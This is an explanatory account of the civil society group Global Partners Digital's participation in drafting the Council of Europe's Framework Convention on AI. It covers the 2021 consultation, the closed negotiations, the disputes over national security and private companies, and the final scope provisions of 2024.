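# Global Partners Digital and the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI

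## How the treaty process began and how Global Partners Digital joined it (2019–2021)

Global Partners Digital (GPD) is a London organisation that works on human rights in internet and technology policy. It took part as a civil society observer in the process that led to the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence ("the Convention"), a treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council adopted the Convention on 17 May 2024. GPD calls itself a "social purpose company" in *Global Digital Compact* (2023), its submission to a United Nations consultation. It advises governments, supports other non-governmental organisations and has advised large technology companies on AI products.

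The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg. It is separate from the European Union, though all EU countries are members. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950, which the European Court of Human Rights applies. Penninckx (2024), in *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, placed the AI treaty in a series with the Council's later treaties on personal data (1981), biomedicine (1997) and cybercrime (2001). Many states outside Europe have joined the cybercrime treaty, called the Budapest Convention, and the people planning an AI treaty hoped it would attract them too.

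A framework convention is a treaty that sets general principles and duties and lets each state that joins choose the laws and policies to carry them out. Later protocols or separate instruments can add detail. This form makes it easier for states with different legal systems to sign the same text. It also leaves more room for weak implementation, so the wording on scope and exceptions is especially important.

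Two committees worked on the treaty. On 11 September 2019 the Committee of Ministers, in which the member governments sit, asked one of them, the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it should contain, according to the Council of Europe's 2020 feasibility study. The study left several options open. According to Digital Watch's *Council of Europe’s CAHAI adopts feasibility study on AI legal framework*, states could update existing treaties, for instance with a protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights, or write a new binding one.

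CAHAI finished in December 2021, and the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) took over in 2022 to negotiate the text. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* reproduces CAI's terms of reference, which called for a framework based on the Council's standards "and conducive to innovation". CAHAI's task had not included the phrase about innovation. CAI kept CAHAI's civil society observers, so GPD did not have to apply again.

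Under the Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2021)3 on intergovernmental committees and subordinate bodies* (2021), observers could attend CAI's meetings but not vote. They paid their own costs and received the committee's documents on the same footing as members, an advantage when meetings were closed to the public. They could also make proposals, but the committee could vote on one only if a member sponsored it. GPD therefore needed a government's support to bring its wording to a vote, which makes its influence on the treaty hard to trace. Penninckx counted 68 non-state observers by 2024, including GPD, Human Rights Watch, Google and Microsoft. From January 2023, states also did much of the drafting in a group that civil society could not attend.

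### The application to join CAHAI

Global Partners Digital (2021) wrote to CAHAI's chair, Gregor Strojin, on 20 April 2021, when the committee had about eight months left. The organisation acknowledged that the work was "well underway" but gave three reasons why the committee should still admit GPD.

The first was experience. GPD was already working on UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, the European Union's proposed AI regulation and resolutions at the United Nations. In 2020 it had published a human rights review of national AI strategies with Stanford University. It had also contributed to human rights impact assessments, which are studies of how a product or policy may affect people's rights.

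GPD then cited its work with the Council's cybercrime office and its role running the secretariat of the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that included 19 Council of Europe members. It also knew Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which were civil society participants in CAHAI. Few civil society organisations had seats, and GPD argued that adding one already used to coordinating with the others would help them divide the work better.

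GPD's last argument was that it could bring to CAHAI the perspectives of its partner organisations in Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and Asia. Many of its partners outside Europe had told it that CAHAI was important but that they had little capacity to take part. States outside Europe would probably be able to join any treaty, and others might copy it into national policy. This was the most distinctive of the three arguments, because several existing observers could have made the other two. It was also the hardest to check, because the letter did not name these partners or explain how GPD would consult them.

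CAHAI admitted GPD at its fifth plenary, held online from 5 to 7 July 2021. The Council of Europe's *Abridged Meeting Report and List of Decisions* (2021) records a unanimous decision to admit all five applicants. The other four were the Istanbul Bar Association, the Law Society of Ireland, the German engineering association VDE and the Partnership on AI, a body that brings together companies and non-profit organisations. The agenda scheduled the hearing for the afternoon of 6 July, with only heads of delegation present, so the decision probably dates from that day or the next. Only one CAHAI plenary remained, so GPD's most detailed contribution to CAHAI was made before it joined, as one of many respondents to a public consultation.

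### What GPD told the 2021 consultation

The consultation gathered views on what a legal framework on AI should contain. The Council of Europe's *Consultation on the elements of a legal framework on AI* describes the resulting analysis as a "non-binding support tool" for the CAHAI group preparing those elements. Richard Wingfield, Global Partners Digital's head of legal affairs, submitted its 18-page reply, *Council of Europe Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2021).

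The questionnaire opened with the definition of AI and offered four substantive options. GPD rejected three:

- With no definition at all, the treaty would deal only with the effects of AI. GPD thought this would leave unclear which technologies it covered, and that states would then apply it in very different ways.
- A broad, technology-neutral definition spoke of techniques that reproduce human cognitive abilities. GPD found it vague and perhaps too wide, with the same risk of divergent national practice.
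- A definition built on machine learning was too narrow, because machine learning is only one part of AI.

GPD chose a definition based on automated decision-making. It argued that this would cover a broad range of systems with reasonable legal certainty and direct attention to how a system affects people in its social setting. The definition suits systems that score benefits claimants or calculate risk scores for courts. It fits less easily with systems that produce text or images without making decisions. GPD did not discuss how the definition would apply to these, although the questionnaire listed deepfakes among the applications for respondents to consider.

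The questionnaire asked respondents to pick up to three areas in which AI posed the highest risk to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. GPD chose justice, law enforcement, and national security and counter-terrorism, according to the Council of Europe's *Compilation of responses to the Multi-Stakeholder Consultation (F to M)* (2021). On justice, it wrote that pretrial risk assessment tools learn from data that reflect past discrimination, and that they could weaken the presumption of innocence and judicial independence. On law enforcement, it cited errors and bias against people of colour in facial recognition and predictive policing, and the danger of mass biometric surveillance. On national security, it was concerned that AI lets states process large amounts of data and track individuals. It asked for due diligence, oversight and safeguards in that field, which presupposes that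 a treaty would cover it.

GPD made these choices under protest, objecting to the ranking of sectors by either risk or benefit. It argued that more than three areas matter, and that singling some out could lead the treaty to do less about the rest. The same sector can also contain both helpful and harmful uses, depending on how someone builds and deploys the system. Even a beneficial tool can deepen inequality if only some groups gain from it. GPD concluded that each application needs its own assessment in context. But with a fixed list of sectors, authorities and companies know in advance whether the rules cover them, and GPD had itself asked for legal certainty in the definition. Its reply did not address this tension.

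In 2021, GPD was cautious about prohibitions. When asked whether states should ban AI systems "proven to violate human rights", it declined to choose because rules at the development stage might remove the risk. For systems with a high risk and a high probability of harm, it chose binding regulation over a ban or a moratorium. It fully agreed that public institutions should not use AI for social scoring, which means using it to promote or discredit a way of life or an opinion. It also said that existing law lacked effective means to restrict applications whose risks cannot be sufficiently reduced, but it did not list uses that the treaty itself should prohibit.

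For private companies GPD turned to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding standard that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles give states a duty to protect people from abuses by business, give companies a responsibility to respect human rights, and call for remedies when harm occurs. GPD drew on the part about companies, which has three practical elements:

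1. The company makes a public policy commitment to respect human rights (Principle 16).
2. It carries out human rights due diligence: it identifies its effects on people's rights, prevents or reduces the harmful ones, and accounts for what it has done (Principles 17 to 21).
3. It provides or supports a remedy for harm that it has caused or contributed to (Principle 22).

GPD offered the principles in answer to a question about the best instruments of self-regulation. According to the Council of Europe compilation, however, it "rather disagreed" both that self-regulation is sufficient and that it works better than government regulation. GPD wanted the drafters of any legal framework to take the principles into account, but how firmly was less clear. Global Partners Digital's *GPD responds to Council Of Europe consultation on a legal framework* (2021), a public summary dated 30 April, recommended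 that a treaty covering the private sector "encourage" companies to meet their responsibilities under the principles. This was a weaker request than a duty on states to require due diligence by law.

The second half of the questionnaire covered what a framework should contain. GPD fully agreed that people should always know when they are dealing with an AI system and when one plays a part in a decision about them, that they should have a right to a meaningful explanation, and that a human judge should review any AI decision in court proceedings. It agreed a little less strongly with a general right to human review of algorithmic decisions. It wrote that liability rules should fill gaps left by data protection and anti-discrimination law, guarantee an effective remedy and deal with cross-border harm, without stifling the development of AI. It also suggested a committee to evaluate how states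 carried out the treaty.

Global Partners Digital (GPD) gave qualified support to the Council of Europe as the body to write such rules, praising its human rights expertise, its court and the precedent of the Budapest Convention. But GPD warned that a treaty written mainly by European governments would not be a global standard, even if others could join later. States with little say in the drafting might develop rival rules, and protection would then differ from region to region. GPD proposed giving non-member states and non-governmental organisations a larger part in the drafting, as it had in its application a few days earlier.

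Global Partners Digital also criticised the consultation itself, because many of the most important questions only let respondents rank options or agree or disagree with broad statements. For example, the section on the elements of a framework asked respondents to rate seventeen statements on a five-point scale, with no space to explain their answers. GPD objected that only institutions could reply, a restriction CAHAI had chosen because it wanted the views of representative bodies. GPD also saw little effort to publicise the consultation outside Europe. ECNL's *AI policy, message delivered* (2021) reports that 234 of the 260 submissions came from Europe. This is consistent with GPD's complaint but doesn't prove it, because a European organisation's questionnaire would probably draw mostly European replies however widely it was advertised.

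### CAHAI's final report and the joint statement

States were already divided when GPD joined the process. At the July 2021 plenary, according to the Council of Europe, some delegations wanted to leave "dual use" systems, which have both civilian and military uses, out of the treaty. Others wanted to cover the civilian uses so that nobody could escape the rules by citing a military purpose. Delegations also disagreed about common rules on civil liability, and there was no clear majority on how to treat research.

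CAHAI adopted its final report at its last plenary, from 30 November to 2 December 2021. The Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022) recommends a binding treaty of general application, with more detailed instruments for particular sectors where states need them. The treaty would apply to the design, development and application of AI by public and private actors. It would not cover national defence, because the Council's founding statute excludes defence from the organisation's work. CAHAI made no recommendation on dual use or national security and left both for further consideration. It allowed for exceptions to the scope but listed none.

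CAHAI proposed sorting AI systems into risk categories, such as low, high and unacceptable. Every system would go through an initial review, and those with clear signs of risk would then get a full assessment of their impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The assessment method, which CAHAI called HUDERIA, did not need to be part of the binding treaty.

CAHAI's proposal would have let states impose a full or partial ban or moratorium on uses of AI that posed an unacceptable risk, but the treaty itself would not have prohibited any use. States could do this only if they had objective evidence of the risk, no other feasible measure would be equally effective, and there was a procedure for lifting the ban if the risk fell. CAHAI drew attention to biometric systems that lead to mass surveillance and to social scoring that decides access to essential services, but it mentioned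 "possible legitimate exceptions" even for these.

Much of this matches what GPD had asked for. CAHAI wanted a definition, coverage of private companies, rights to information and human review, consistency with UN and EU rules, and a committee to support implementation. For the public sector it recommended a focus on law enforcement, justice and public administration, the three sectors where GPD had said a binding instrument was needed. The overlap is poor evidence of influence. The Council of Europe compilation shows that the Saratov State Law Academy in Russia, which fully agreed that self-regulation by companies was sufficient, ticked the same three sectors and the same three areas of highest risk as GPD. A committee of the parties was already a standard feature of Council of Europe treaties. The UN Guiding Principles, GPD's most specific proposal on companies, do not appear in CAHAI's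 report.

The questionnaire listed national security among the areas of risk, and GPD selected it. But the later question about where a binding instrument was needed did not list national security, so respondents who feared AI in that area had no option except "other" for saying that a treaty should cover it. CAHAI's report left the negotiators to decide whether it should.

The day after CAHAI's last session, GPD signed a statement with AlgorithmWatch, the Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis, and the Conference of International Non-Governmental Organisations of the Council of Europe (CINGO). AlgorithmWatch's *Joint Statement on the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* expresses deep regret at "many Member States' clear intention to narrow the scope" of a future framework and to weaken its safeguards. It does not identify the states or the exceptions they wanted. CAHAI's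 recommendation still covered both public and private actors, so the complaint seems to concern the positions governments had taken in the discussions more than the text they had just adopted.

The signatories were much warmer about the Council itself, praising its efforts to let some civil society organisations take a meaningful part in CAHAI. They asked it to keep both formal and informal participation open when governments began to negotiate the treaty in 2022.

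## Closed drafting and the dispute over scope (2022 to March 2024)

CAI began work in April 2022. Its chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, put forward a first treaty text, the zero draft, on 30 June. Governments then argued for almost two years about whom the treaty should bind.

### The zero draft

Article 4 of the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applied the treaty to the design, development and application of AI "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors", but excluded systems used for purposes related to national defence. Article 6 added requirements for public bodies alone, such as checking in advance that using a system is necessary and proportionate, but the rest of the draft applied to companies too. Statewatch, the civil liberties group that published the restricted text, incorrectly wrote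 that the draft covered only AI operated by the public sector.

The draft treated national security differently from defence. Article 8 let states restrict certain individual rights in the interests of national security, such as the right to learn that an AI system had helped make a decision. Any restriction had to have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. The treaty would therefore have covered an intelligence agency's AI, although the agency could sometimes have withheld the fact that it had used AI.

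Article 14 contained red lines, meaning uses of AI that the treaty itself would prohibit:

1. Public authorities could not use biometrics "to identify, categorise or infer emotions of individuals".
2. Nobody could use social scoring to decide access to essential services if it led to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from.
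3. Public authorities could not use AI for other purposes that were incompatible with the core values of democratic societies, had no legitimate aim and were unnecessary in such a society.

This went further than CAHAI, which had left bans to individual states.

The Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft* (2022) records differing reactions to the text. Japan called the scope "unclear and too broad" and listed all three prohibitions among the provisions it found too ambitious. Sweden asked why the chair had chosen these particular uses to ban. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation working on responsible AI, saw no good reason to limit two of the three bans to public authorities, since private power now rivals public power in many fields. Microsoft supported the draft's general direction, including the aim of narrowing the gap between the rules for public bodies and those for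 companies. GPD's comments added the words "vulnerable to discrimination" to a clause on equality before the law, in the description of the groups whose rights AI must not compromise.

### The European Union asks for more time

The EU was still negotiating its own AI Act, and its 27 countries made up more than half of the Council of Europe's members. At CAI's second plenary, from 21 to 23 September 2022, the EU delegation announced that neither the European Commission nor any EU state could take an official position on the zero draft until the EU had agreed a negotiating mandate. The Commission and EU states could still ask questions, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on that plenary. CAI's next plenary moved from November 2022 to January 2023.

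GPD and seven other organisations objected in a joint reply. CADE's *Civil society organisations urge EU not to delay development* places the reply after the September plenary. The reply probably appeared before 9 November, when GPD referred to a "recent joint statement" about the delay. In the text published by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, the signatories accepted that the AI Act and the Convention overlapped, but argued that they served different purposes. The ministries working on the Act dealt mainly with the EU's internal market, while those working on the treaty were responsible for fundamental rights. The signatories thought coordination was justified, but suspending the talks was not.

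In *Why the EU should reconsider its stance* (2022), GPD argued against delaying the Convention. Its most concrete argument was that a delay would leave people in Council of Europe states outside the EU without binding rules for longer, because the AI Act would reach those countries only where a system had an effect within the EU market. GPD also worried that a pause could undo progress already made, though it admitted that nobody could yet tell whether the final treaty would protect human rights adequately.

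The EU had a legal reason for waiting. Its governments gave the Commission a mandate in November 2022 because, as Statewatch quotes the decision, the treaty "may affect existing and foreseeable future common Union rules". The postponement caused a delay of about two months. The EU's involvement may have had a more lasting effect on who took part in the negotiations. Merve Hickok, Marc Rotenberg and Karine Caunes of the Center for AI and Digital Policy argued in Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023) that many delegates now came from economic ministries. Two months earlier, GPD had written that the ministries in CAI were those responsible for fundamental rights.

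### How the drafting group closed its doors

At the September plenary, CAI also set up a drafting group composed only of potential Parties to the treaty (states and the European Union), according to the Council of Europe's list of decisions. This mattered more to GPD because civil society observers could not attend the group.

Euractiv, a news outlet covering EU policy, gave a different account, which Statewatch relayed in January 2023. Anonymous sources told Euractiv that the United States had proposed the closed group so that countries' positions would not become public. They said that CAI had taken no formal decision in September and that the secretariat, under American pressure, had recorded the proposal in the minutes as a decision. The official report does not name the United States, but it confirms that some delegations wanted a smaller group and wished to describe the draft publicly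 only after agreeing on its main elements.

CAI considered the question openly at its third plenary, from 11 to 13 January 2023, so any doubt about September mattered less after that. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on the plenary names six organisations that had written to the chair in protest: AlgorithmWatch, CINGO, Homo Digitalis, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, Fair Trials and the Istanbul Bar Association. GPD is not among them. The six asked to join the drafting group or at least observe its work. Four member states supported closer observation.

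Schneider replied that involving civil society did not mean opening every discussion to everyone, and that outside groups had already helped to shape the treaty through CAHAI. He proposed a procedure that would keep observers involved:

- A plenary would take place before and after each drafting meeting, and observers could attend both.
- Observers could comment and propose wording for the drafting group to consider.
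- Within a few days of each drafting meeting they would receive the new text with reasons for the changes.

CAI endorsed this procedure and kept the drafting group closed. Observers could therefore see what had changed and why, but could not hear which government had asked for a change or respond to arguments as they were made.

Eleven organisations, including GPD, later called the exclusion "contrary to the established Council of Europe practice", although Schneider had also cited long-established practice to defend it. The precedents are mixed. Hickok and her co-authors wrote in Verfassungsblog that the Council had drafted its cybercrime convention behind closed doors but had let civil society help shape the update of its data protection treaty. The organisations' other argument was stronger. Under its terms of reference, CAI was to help strengthen the "meaningful participation of civil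 society in its work". This did not guarantee observers a seat in every meeting, but it is hard to reconcile with removing them from the main negotiating room.

### The revised zero draft

The chair's second text, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is dated 6 January 2023. It still covered public and private actors and excluded national defence, but it dropped the three prohibitions. Article 24 only required each state to make it possible to impose a moratorium or ban where its own authorities considered this "appropriate and necessary". The first draft had required objective evidence of an unacceptable risk before a state used this power. The revised draft removed that test, which gave states more freedom to decide whether to ban a system.

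The chair also loosened the rules on risk assessment. The zero draft would have had states adopt an assessment method based on a model in the treaty's appendix, but the revised draft instead had them give AI providers and users "effective guidance". CAI decided in January that the full assessment method, HUDERIA, would be a separate, non-binding document.

GPD and six other observers responded to the new direction on 28 January. Access Now's *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023) asked the negotiators to treat CAHAI's report as a minimum. It called for a treaty that covered the public and private sectors "without blanket exemptions", including national security and dual-use systems. The signatories also wanted a ban on AI that posed an unacceptable risk to human rights, such as inherently discriminatory biometrics and systems leading to mass surveillance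 in policing or migration. They asked for mandatory, publicly available impact assessments for public bodies.

GPD was more favourable when it wrote alone in April. Its *First thoughts on the revised zero draft* (2023) called the text "a step in the right direction". GPD welcomed the draft's grounding in existing human rights treaties, its fit with the AI principles of UNESCO and the OECD, and the right to know when one is dealing with an AI system. It noted that the draft did not mention the right to an effective remedy but thought that the provisions on transparency, accountability and redress would support it. GPD then raised five problems.

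The draft convention defined "artificial intelligence system", "provider" and "user" differently from the proposed EU AI Act and other instruments, although CAHAI had recommended compatible terms. GPD wanted precise definitions that later technology would not make obsolete.

GPD asked CAI to delete the national defence exclusion or replace it with a more generic clause that did not use the term and left interpretation "to the appropriate bodies". The Council's statute would still have kept defence outside its remit, but the treaty would no longer have contained an explicit exclusion that states could interpret broadly to cover dual-use or security systems.

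GPD pointed out that the draft did not prohibit any use of AI or define categories of high-risk AI. It cited the January statement's call for prohibitions but itself asked only for clarification. It saw advantages in a flexible framework but warned that states might classify and ban systems in very different ways. GPD compared the draft with CAHAI's risk categories and did not mention that the chair's first draft had contained prohibitions.

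GPD called for independent oversight nationally and at the Council of Europe, with a role for human rights institutions and civil society. The revised draft already required independent national authorities, but at the Council level it provided only for periodic consultations among the states.

A state joining a treaty can make a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of a provision for that state. The draft allowed no reservations, which GPD welcomed, but it expected governments to reopen the point, based on its experience of the UN cybercrime negotiations. If reservations proved necessary to attract more states, GPD wanted them limited to listed provisions, as in the Budapest Convention.

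GPD was right to expect trouble over reservations. The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft* of July 2023 had the ban on them in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed. According to a note, CAI would decide later whether to allow any.

### The eight demands of July 2023

Three days before that draft appeared, GPD and ten other organisations published a longer statement, Digitale Gesellschaft's *Negotiations of Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023). It made eight demands:

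1. The treaty should cover public and private entities and should not exempt national defence or national security.
2. It should state established rights as rights and not rewrite them as "principles", which governments might treat as mere guidelines.
3. International human rights law should take precedence over domestic law.
4. Impact assessments should be mandatory for AI deployed by public entities and for other high-risk systems.
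5. The results should be public, in a register of such systems.
6. There should be clear criteria for prohibiting unacceptable systems.
7. States should not restrict effective remedies and procedural rights.
8. Independent bodies with enough money and staff should oversee the treaty.

The second and third demands were new and concerned how strongly the treaty would bind the states that joined it. The revised draft repeatedly called on states to act "in accordance with" their domestic law. If each country's existing law determines what a duty requires, joining the treaty may change little.

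The signatories had weakened their position on red lines since January, when they wanted the treaty to prohibit certain uses. In July they asked that each state "provide for a moratorium or ban on certain applications" where it considered this appropriate and necessary, which closely follows the wording of the revised draft. They also asked for guidelines and criteria, but each state would still decide whether to impose a ban. They gave no reason for the change in the statement, but they may have concluded that they could not get the prohibitions restored.

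### National security

The Council's statute excludes national defence but not national security, a wider field that can include intelligence work and counter-terrorism. Japan had asked in 2022 how the two terms differed, and doubted that anyone could separate military from civilian AI at the design stage. The International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation of judges and lawyers, had objected even to the defence exclusion. In comments included in the Council of Europe's compilation, it pointed out that limiting what the Council may regulate does not stop human rights law from applying to military matters. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights, for example, sets conditions for suspending some rights in wartime, which presupposes that those rights otherwise apply.

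CINGO argued against a blanket exemption for national security in a statement that GPD and six other observers endorsed. ECNL, which represented CINGO in CAI, published a summary. The argument starts from the European Convention on Human Rights, which every Council member must ratify and which has no such exemption. It lets states restrict certain rights on national security grounds, but only if the restriction is defined in law and is necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. The UN's covenant on civil and political rights takes a similar approach. A government that wants to use AI to monitor suspects therefore already has to justify the interference case by case, and CINGO saw no reason for an AI treaty to set a lower standard.

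CINGO offered two ways to write this into the scope. The treaty could leave national security unmentioned, so that national courts would balance it against individual rights under existing law. Or it could name national security as a legitimate ground for restrictions, provided they were proportionate and clearly established in law. The first option resembled what GPD had suggested for defence in April.

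The July 2023 draft came close to the second. The chair had dropped the defence exclusion and allowed exceptions to the treaty's principles for national security and defence only where a state's domestic law and international obligations already permitted them. GPD had asked for the same approach to defence, though others had asked for it earlier. The chair's new wording had not yet gone before the committee.

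The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 18 December, again included a proposal to exclude national defence, along with four competing clauses on national security. Two did not require states to apply the treaty to AI that protected "essential national security interests". Another preserved each state's power to take the measures "that it determines are necessary". The fourth let a state restrict particular provisions if the AI activities were necessary to protect essential security interests. This was the closest to CINGO's second wording, but it did not mention proportionality or a basis in law.

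All four clauses required states to respect international human rights law, which weakens the claim that an exemption would leave people unprotected. European governments would still answer to the European Court of Human Rights. People would, however, lose the treaty's own protections, such as risk assessment and the duty to tell them about AI decisions. These protections matter most when systems are secret, because people who do not know that an algorithm has flagged them can hardly go to court. The loss would be greater in non-European states, which the Court does not oversee.

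### Companies and the wish to include the United States

Some governments had wanted a narrower treaty from the start. According to the Council of Europe, some delegations at the September 2022 plenary suggested concentrating on public authorities, and some warned against burdening innovation or duplicating human rights law. Non-European states in particular argued that a treaty with global ambitions should not be written only from a European point of view. In its written comments, Switzerland argued more moderately that the treaty should reflect the different responsibilities of governments and companies.

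The United States proposed the narrowest scope. Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down* (2023) quoted an American proposal to limit the treaty to AI used "by or on behalf of the Party". A state could then declare that it would also cover private companies. Treaties that allow such choices usually bind everyone by default and let states opt out. Euractiv noted that an opt-in would spare a government the embarrassment of publicly refusing to cover companies. It also reported that the committee's secretariat had gone along with the idea to secure American participation.

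The July 2023 draft avoided the question. Its article on scope covered AI systems with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, without mentioning public or private actors. In December the disagreement was visible in three options:

- **Option A** covered all such systems, whoever ran them.
- **Option B** applied the treaty to public authorities and those acting for them. For other private entities, each state would only take "appropriate steps" to realise the treaty.
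- **Option C** had the same broad scope as A but set unequal duties. States would have to ensure that public authorities complied, while they would address risks from companies "progressively".

GPD had changed its emphasis since 2021, when it recommended that a treaty "encourage" companies to meet their human rights responsibilities, which was close to Option B. By July 2023 it was asking for a binding treaty that covered companies without blanket exemptions, and on 5 March 2024 it signed an open letter calling for equal coverage of the public and private sectors. The two positions are compatible, since a treaty can cover companies while imposing only weak duties on them. But in 2021 no government had publicly proposed leaving companies out. Once the United States did, whether to cover companies came before how strict their duties should be.

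The talks stalled in January 2024. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that bound companies, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). The European Commission opposed exempting companies, and Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* reports that it offered an opt-out as a compromise. GPD had criticised the EU in 2022 for holding up the talks, but the EU was now the most powerful defender of the scope GPD wanted.

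American industry groups had their own reasons for opposing binding duties on companies. Three of them, including the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA), argued in a letter to the US secretary of state that such duties would give regulatory authority to an unelected European body and could weaken American leadership in AI. SIIA's *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts* describes the letter, but its headline reverses the coalition's position.

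The diplomatic case for a concession was that a treaty without the United States would reach few of the companies building the most advanced AI. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* notes that the treaty's power and reach would shrink if the United States, Canada and Japan stayed out. But American membership would do little about those companies if securing it meant exempting them. It would still bind the US government's use of AI and might make later agreements easier.

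GPD had promoted the treaty as a possible global standard, naming the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel as likely members in both its 2022 article and its April 2023 analysis. It did not discuss in either piece how much of the scope it would give up for their signatures. The governments that could give the treaty global reach could therefore also demand a narrower scope, and the treaty's coverage of companies was still unsettled when CAI met for its final round of talks in March 2024.

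## The final text and Global Partners Digital's assessment (spring 2024)

CAI finished the treaty text at its tenth plenary, on 14 March 2024. The closed drafting group produced the clause on private companies at the very end. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic politician who followed the talks for the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, wrote in a Council of Europe report that the plenary had no time to analyse or debate it meaningfully. Less than three weeks later, Global Partners Digital's *The world's first treaty on AI* (2024) described the organisation as "cautiously optimistic" about the result. GPD assessed the March draft, but Article 3, which sets the treaty's scope and caused most of the argument, barely changed before the Council adopted the Convention in May.

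Along with the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) published an Explanatory Report that comments on each article. The report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, but Stoyanova (2025) argued in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that lawyers can use it as a supplementary guide to the treaty's meaning because the drafters negotiated the two documents together.

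### Public authorities and private companies

Article 3(1)(a) of the text published by the Council of Europe (2024) requires each Party to apply the Convention to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. Under the Explanatory Report, public authorities include any public body, from a municipality to a supranational organisation, and private persons who exercise official powers. The Convention therefore covers a company that assesses benefit claims under a government contract.

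For all other private actors, Article 3(1)(b) only obliges a Party to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. The Party must state in a declaration which of two routes it will take:

- It can apply Chapters II to VI of the Convention to private actors. These chapters contain the rules on human rights, transparency, non-discrimination, privacy, remedies and risk management.
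- It can take "other appropriate measures".

A Party can change its declaration at any time. Neither route lets it depart from its existing international obligations on human rights.

GPD wrote that "other appropriate measures" could include non-binding codes or self-regulation. The Explanatory Report supports this reading. It states that a Party does not necessarily need new legislation and may use "administrative and voluntary measures", and elsewhere it lists industry agreements that facilitate self-regulation. But the report sets no minimum, so it is hard to know when a voluntary code would fall short. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, by International Commission of Jurists staff members Babická and Giacomin, goes too far in arguing that neither the treaty nor the report clarifies what these measures can be, since the report gives examples.

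A Party that relies on a voluntary code still has a binding duty to address the risks, and according to the report, addressing them means more than acknowledging them. European states also have duties under the European Convention on Human Rights to protect people from abuses by private actors, and a code alone may not satisfy those duties.

The first route is also less strict than it sounds, because the report's list of possible measures, which includes non-binding ones, applies to the whole Convention. A Party that chooses to apply the treaty to companies could therefore still rely partly on guidance or existing laws. Stoyanova found the two routes hard to tell apart. The clearest difference is that the first route requires the Party to meet a list of specific duties, while the second sets only a general aim.

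### An example: a private employer's hiring system

Suppose a supermarket chain uses an AI system to score job applications and reject the weakest ones. The Explanatory Report names staff recruitment among the uses of AI that can harm people's rights.

State A has declared that it applies Chapters II to VI to private actors. It must have measures in place to secure the following:

1. Someone identifies the system's risks, such as discrimination against women, then documents, monitors and reduces them. Where appropriate, testing takes place before the chain first uses the system (Article 16).
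2. A rejected applicant can get enough information to contest the decision and can complain to a competent authority (Article 14).
3. The applicant has effective procedural safeguards, which according to the Explanatory Report should include human oversight, such as a person reviewing the decision (Article 15).

The duties in Articles 14 and 15 apply only if the system significantly affects human rights, and State A decides whether it does. The Convention does not bind the supermarket chain directly. State A has to implement these duties domestically, and it may conclude that its existing equality and data protection laws already do so. A rejected applicant would normally have to rely on those national laws.

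State B has chosen other measures. It must still address the risk of discriminatory hiring, but it could do so by combining existing discrimination law with a voluntary code for employers. The Convention would not require it to ensure that the applicant gets information about the decision or has somewhere to complain. Someone who suspects discrimination might then have a legal right not to be discriminated against but no way to find out how the system scored them.

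If a recruitment firm used the same software to select staff for a ministry, State B would have the same duties as State A, because the firm would be acting for a public authority.

### National security, research and defence

Under Article 3(2), a Party "shall not be required to apply" the Convention to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the Party's democratic institutions and processes.

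GPD said this meant the Convention "will not apply" to AI systems with national security implications. That is inaccurate in two respects. Article 3(2) does not require Parties to apply the treaty to their security services, but it allows them to. Article 3(4), by contrast, excludes national defence altogether, in language taken from the Council of Europe's statute. The Council kept to this distinction when it announced the treaty's adoption.

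GPD's phrase "national security implications" is also too broad. The exception depends on the purpose of an activity, so the treaty still covers a system with both security and civilian uses when its use is unrelated to national security. It also covers ordinary policing, unless national security interests are at stake. A government need not apply the Convention when its intelligence agency uses facial recognition to follow a suspected spy, but it must when police use the same software to find a shoplifter.

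In practice, though, GPD may prove nearly right. Governments have little reason to take on duties the treaty exempts them from. Neither Article 3 nor the Explanatory Report defines national security, so governments can interpret it broadly. Ævarsdóttir also pointed out in her Council of Europe report that Parties do not have to report on their use of this exception, although they must report on their approach to companies.

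Other human rights law still applies. According to the Explanatory Report, security measures that interfere with human rights must have a basis in law and respect the essence of those rights. They must also be necessary and proportionate where a state's human rights treaties require this. As under the December 2023 options, people lose only the AI treaty's own protections.

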